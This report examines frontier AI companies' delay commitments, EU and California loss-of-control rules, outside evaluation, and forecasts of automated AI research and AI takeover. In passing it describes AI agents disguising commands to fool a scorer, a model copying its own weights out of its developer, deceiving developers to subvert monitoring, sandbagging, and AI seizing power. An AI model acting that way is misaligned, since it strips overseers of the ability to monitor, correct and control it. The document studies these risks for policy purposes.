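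Anthropic now commits itself to delay in only two situations, both involving a model that has crossed, or is about to cross, its automated-research threshold:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

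Several companies may instead be close together, with at least one of them having weak or unknown safeguards, and this is probably the most likely situation. Anthropic would then have no obligation to delay, though it says it would strongly consider a pause.

Anthropic has slowed down without a rule requiring it to. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that on 30 November Dario Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security. The delay had already helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

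Amodei also introduced a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, which targets the feedback loop behind a software intelligence explosion. Even if building each model took no time, this wait would limit self-improvement to 26 rounds a year, while the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for the industry would limit it to four to six. The 14-day wait would therefore prevent the fastest kind of explosion but give people little time to study each model. Because the wait is voluntary, Anthropic may lengthen it but could also drop it.

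### Loss of control in European and Californian law

The EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 law address loss of control, but neither specifies a capability level at which a developer must stop.

The Code covers the most capable general-purpose models. It is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Code defines loss of control broadly and lists possible sources of the risk, including deception, self-replication, power-seeking, resistance to having goals changed, and AI that creates or improves other AI.

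Companies that sign the Code must divide each such risk into measurable tiers based on what models can do, with at least one tier that their model has not yet reached. They must also explain which tiers they consider acceptable and not go ahead with a model whose risk is unacceptable. The Code therefore requires a threshold for loss of control but lets each company propose where to set it. If a model copies its own weights out of the company, the developer must report this to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning of it.

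SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk by the amount of harm a single incident could cause, which must be more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. It lists a model evading the control of its developer or user as one way this could happen. Large developers must publish a framework that sets thresholds for such risks, and must explain how they manage the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight.

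They must also report certain incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Two kinds are directly relevant:

- People lose control of a model and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The Hugging Face attack shows how narrow these categories are. Nobody has reported an injury, so the first would not apply. Whether the second applies is debatable, because the agents that disguised their commands were trying to fool a scorer, in a test designed to measure hacking, not deception. The breakout therefore might not count as a loss-of-control incident, though California could have other grounds for requiring a report.

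SB 53 also makes a developer liable for breaking its own published framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The penalties make promises more credible, but they also give companies a reason to promise less or use vaguer words. Anthropic covers SB 53 in a separate compliance document, so a commitment in its scaling policy may not carry the same legal force.

### Who should decide that a line has been crossed

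Companies mostly define their own thresholds, test their own models against them and judge the results. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 named outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and sandbagging, but none for self-improvement. It also criticises OpenAI for never defining which safeguards would be good enough for a Critical model. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the latest version of Google's framework as an improvement, but says it still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

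Competition makes companies' judgement of themselves less trustworthy. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI said it might release a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Google can take rivals' weaker protections into account, and Anthropic's promises to delay depend on what its competitors do. Each company can therefore use the others' behaviour to justify its own, and a single careless developer could weaken the commitments of all three.

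The case for flexible thresholds is still quite strong. Anthropic's original threshold for autonomous replication might have required expensive safeguards at a level of ability that turned out not to need them. Fixed tests also go out of date, as Anthropic's autonomy tests did. Stix and colleagues found disagreement about which abilities matter, so any numbers written into law today would probably be wrong.

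That is a good reason to allow definitions to change, but it doesn't justify letting the company that benefits decide when to change them or whether its models meet them. Anthropic's revisions in April and July both had reasonable explanations, but both also made the threshold harder to cross while the company's research was speeding up. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company changed a definition to correct it or because the change was convenient. A company could remove much of this suspicion and keep most of its flexibility by applying each new definition only to models it hasn't started training.

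The companies accept that outsiders should have a larger role. Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. OpenAI has called for international standards and says nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

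METR's work at Anthropic is an early version of such a role. METR saw private data and reached a less reassuring conclusion than Anthropic did about whether the company had crossed its own threshold. However, Anthropic invited METR in, could redact what it published, and did not have to act on its conclusion. An outside evaluator with a right of access and the authority to declare a threshold crossed would be a much stronger check, even if the threshold's definition remained imperfect.

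## The order of the milestones and when forecasters expect them

Safeguards can take months or years to put in place, so companies and governments need some idea of which milestone will come first and how soon. Forecasts range from 2027 to the middle of the century. In November 2026, some forecasters moved their dates much earlier after METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

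Five days after that report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published new AI Futures Project forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of the group's forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They define this milestone roughly as the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of its arriving in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

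In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated the probability that AI would soon build its own successor without human involvement, according to The Decoder. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveyed a panel of experts about AGI in April and May. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI has a target date for an AI researcher, which is a goal rather than a forecast.

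| Source | Milestone | Date or probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2026) | Adequacy in AI research | About 2028 | |
| Cotra (2026) | Parity in AI research | About 2030 | |
| Cotra (2026) | Supremacy in AI research | About 2031 | |
| Cotra (January 2026) | Self-sufficient AI population | Possible by 2031, more likely than not by 2036 | |
| Clark (May 2026) | AI builds its successor without people | About 60% by the end of 2028 | |
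| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A company target |
| Lifland and colleagues (November 2026) | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues (November 2026) | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | The same |
| Forecasting Research Institute (spring 2026) | AGI | Median of 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |

Cotra estimated on Planned Obsolescence that AI would reach adequacy in research in roughly a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy less than a year after that.

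The forecasts depend on the conditions in the last column. The Institute's experts gave a median chance of 80% that AGI would arrive before 2100. Their median date of 2050 assumes that it does, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%. The AI Futures Project's condition makes its forecasts hard to score, because companies have already begun to delay models. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, it may be unclear whether the forecasters were wrong or the companies slowed down enough to change the outcome.

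### What changed in November

Using METR's estimates, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Run the group's full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
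| Extend the growing effect of each point on Epoch AI's capabilities index on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how automated its research tasks are | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

The full model gives a later date if it must also match an estimated speed-up of only 1.2 times in May.

Nearly all of these estimates rest on data from one company, so they are less independent than they look. *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that AI Futures Project bases its published forecasts partly on its models and partly on intuition.

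The estimate of AI's contribution depends heavily on which speed-up is used. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, its contribution would be about 1.7 times by METR's figure of 1.9 for Anthropic (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), but only about 1.3 times by METR's figure of 1.4 for all companies (1 + 0.8 × 0.4). According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, so the lower estimate is close to the top of his range.

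Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent improvement, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

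Other companies have reported that AI is helping to build AI. *2027*, a personal blog by therandomarchivist, reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October that AI was already speeding up the company's model training and releases. It also reports that OpenAI has rated a new Astra model High, the lower of its two thresholds for self-improvement. Neither claim shows that AI can do research without people.

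### How much of the disagreement is about definitions

Cotra warns that a new definition can double or triple a short forecast, and her own dates also depend on the definition. In early 2026, she could have forecast "powerful AI" in two years if the term meant adequacy in AI research, or in ten if it meant a self-sufficient population.

Part of the gap between Clark and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts also comes from how they define their milestones. Clark's covers one kind of work, building AI. The Institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI could build its successors for years before it outperformed 90% of diplomats or head teachers.

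But definitions can't explain the gap between those experts and the AI Futures Project. Top-expert-dominating AI is probably harder to reach than the Institute's AGI, yet the AI Futures Project expects it decades earlier. The experts answered before METR's report, but in August Kokotajlo already gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, so most of the gap seems to be real disagreement.

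The phrase "losing control" causes similar confusion. According to thezvi, Eli Lifland said in November that he was very worried humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Someone asked whether he meant that AI would prevent people from shutting it down. An OpenAI employee known as roon replied that some people use such phrases to mean human extinction and others to mean something closer to gradual disempowerment. thezvi considers a point of no return in 2027 realistic but unlikely.

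### What remains when the definitions match

METR (2025) examined two of the underlying disagreements separately in a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters (people with strong records of general forecasting). It asked them how likely AI progress would be to more than triple in speed if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. It also asked how likely such an acceleration would be to transform society.

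People can agree on when research will be automated and still disagree greatly about the danger. For example, two forecasters might both see a 60% chance of parity in AI research by the end of 2028. One thinks there is an 80% chance that progress would then triple in speed, and a 70% chance that the resulting AI could seize power within a year. Her estimate for the whole sequence is 34% (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7). The other puts those two chances at 25% and 30%, so his estimate is 4.5%.

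The evidence on acceleration is still thin. Infobae reports that METR changed its understanding of what might slow progress several times during its assessment, and that it has no confidence in its conclusion that there are no major obstacles ahead.

Forecasters therefore fill some gaps by judgement. In the AI Futures Project's August update, Brendan Halstead adjusted the model's estimate of the time between an automated coder and top-expert-dominating AI. He gave a 25% chance that unknown delays would make this take at least six months. He also gave equal chances to a maximum of two years, five years, ten years or no maximum, because the model left out the possibility that AI would speed up chip design and production.

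Forecasters also disagree about how quickly physical production would follow. In Cotra's dates, a self-sufficient AI population becomes more likely than not about five years after AI reaches supremacy in AI research. During those years, AI might be able to seize power but still need people.

In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra calls self-sufficiency a fairly late milestone and suggests weaker versions that might be more useful for policy. One could ask how many people a given population of AI systems would need, and whether those people would need specialist knowledge or could follow the AI's directions. People with rare skills would be harder to replace if they refused to cooperate.

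### Two possible orders

These disagreements lead to two different orders of events.

| | Research first | Economy first |
|---|---|---|
| Order | AI automates AI research, then becomes able to seize power, then transforms the economy | AI transforms ordinary work, then takes over AI research, then becomes able to seize power |
| Speed of research | Automated research accelerates without many more chips | Experiments need more chips, which take years to build |
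| How AI gains broad skills | Research produces AI that learns new skills quickly | AI has to learn on the job in real organisations |
| Adoption | Companies automate their own research long before most customers reorganise | Companies sell AI widely, and customers adopt it quickly |
| Last chance to intervene | Before AI takes over research, or within months afterwards | Before people depend on AI too heavily to switch it off |

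In an interview that Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı* describes, Kokotajlo predicted that companies would first automate coding and AI research, and that models would then improve themselves until they became superintelligent. He expected mass unemployment to begin between 2028 and 2030. He gave about a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2029, and about a 70% chance that the present course ends in a catastrophe such as human extinction.

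Cotra expects AI that emerges from such a feedback loop to develop new weapons quickly and overpower humanity easily, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). She also said that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", which is a simple extrapolation and not necessarily her own forecast.

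If research comes first, the last chance to intervene could pass while the economy still looks normal. Suppose AI takes over a company's research in March 2028 and becomes able to seize power that December, but unemployment doesn't rise until 2030. A government that waited for job losses would be more than a year too late. In March, only the company's staff and perhaps a few outside evaluators would know it was time to act.

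Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause before anyone builds a superhuman AI researcher, followed by an international agreement. They argue that companies are not on track to align such a system, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would put people in an extremely bad position. They also think China could probably steal the training method, and perhaps the model itself, so a pause might be harder to maintain once the system exists.

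The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives a reason to expect the economy to change first. He argues in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real work inside organisations. That takes time, partly because developers have to wait for the data and partly because people may not want to be test subjects for a system that still has faults. If the same is true of the skills needed to seize power, such as managing supplies or manipulating officials, AI would have to spread widely before it became good at them, and people would notice.

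An economy-first order would probably give people more time, but the last chance might be harder to recognise. As in the invented timeline with the electricity grid, a government could miss its last chance during an economic boom because switching off AI would end the boom.

The speed-up at Anthropic fits the start of the research-first order, but no one has tested whether faster research would soon produce AI able to seize power.

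Christiano had expected economic growth to accelerate first, but Mother Jones reports that he now sees a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster could kill very large numbers of people or the government could be overthrown. A takeover that soon would leave no time for the four-year doubling of world output in his definition of a slow takeoff. Mother Jones describes his warning as an outlier and says most people in AI safety still think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away.

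### How earlier forecasts have fared

None of the later milestones has happened, so forecasters' track record covers only the steps leading up to them. Some of those forecasts were much too early and others much too late.

In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Cotra gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, according to Astral Codex Ten. She now thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not by 2036. Her definitions changed, but self-sufficiency is a very demanding milestone, so her expectations have clearly moved much earlier.

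AI 2027 described a takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Its dates were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when he and his co-authors began writing, as Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By August, the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate of the pace to 70–90%. It also noted that China had not merged its AI projects, although the scenario had predicted a merger for mid-2026.

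An article on the blog Second Thoughts argued that even 65% was too high, because it mainly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. By the forecasters' own estimate, AI's boost to research was only 17% of what they had predicted. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's figures that AI's effect on the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. AI's contribution has probably grown quickly, but such a large reversal also suggests that nobody can measure it very well yet.

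The group's medians have moved a lot within a year:

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland now expect a superhuman AI researcher sooner than they expected, back in April, to see an automated coder, which is an easier milestone. In August, the group found it somewhat encouraging that three ways of forecasting the automated coder gave similar dates. But all three underestimated how quickly progress was accelerating. Under even the group's most aggressive model, there was less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as the one the group inferred from METR's report three months later.

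More cautious forecasters made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) argued that full automation of AI research before 2028 would probably require a breakthrough that departed from existing trends. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* later raised its forecast of progress in 2026 from slightly slower than in 2025 to considerably faster.

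Anthropic's forecast, by contrast, looks too early. The company predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, which Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* judged unlikely. In November 2026, Anthropic still needed its researchers.

This record is a reason to distrust any single date, including 2027. thezvi argues that a plan is bad if it assumes the crucial events will come after 2027, or if it depends on them happening in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer.
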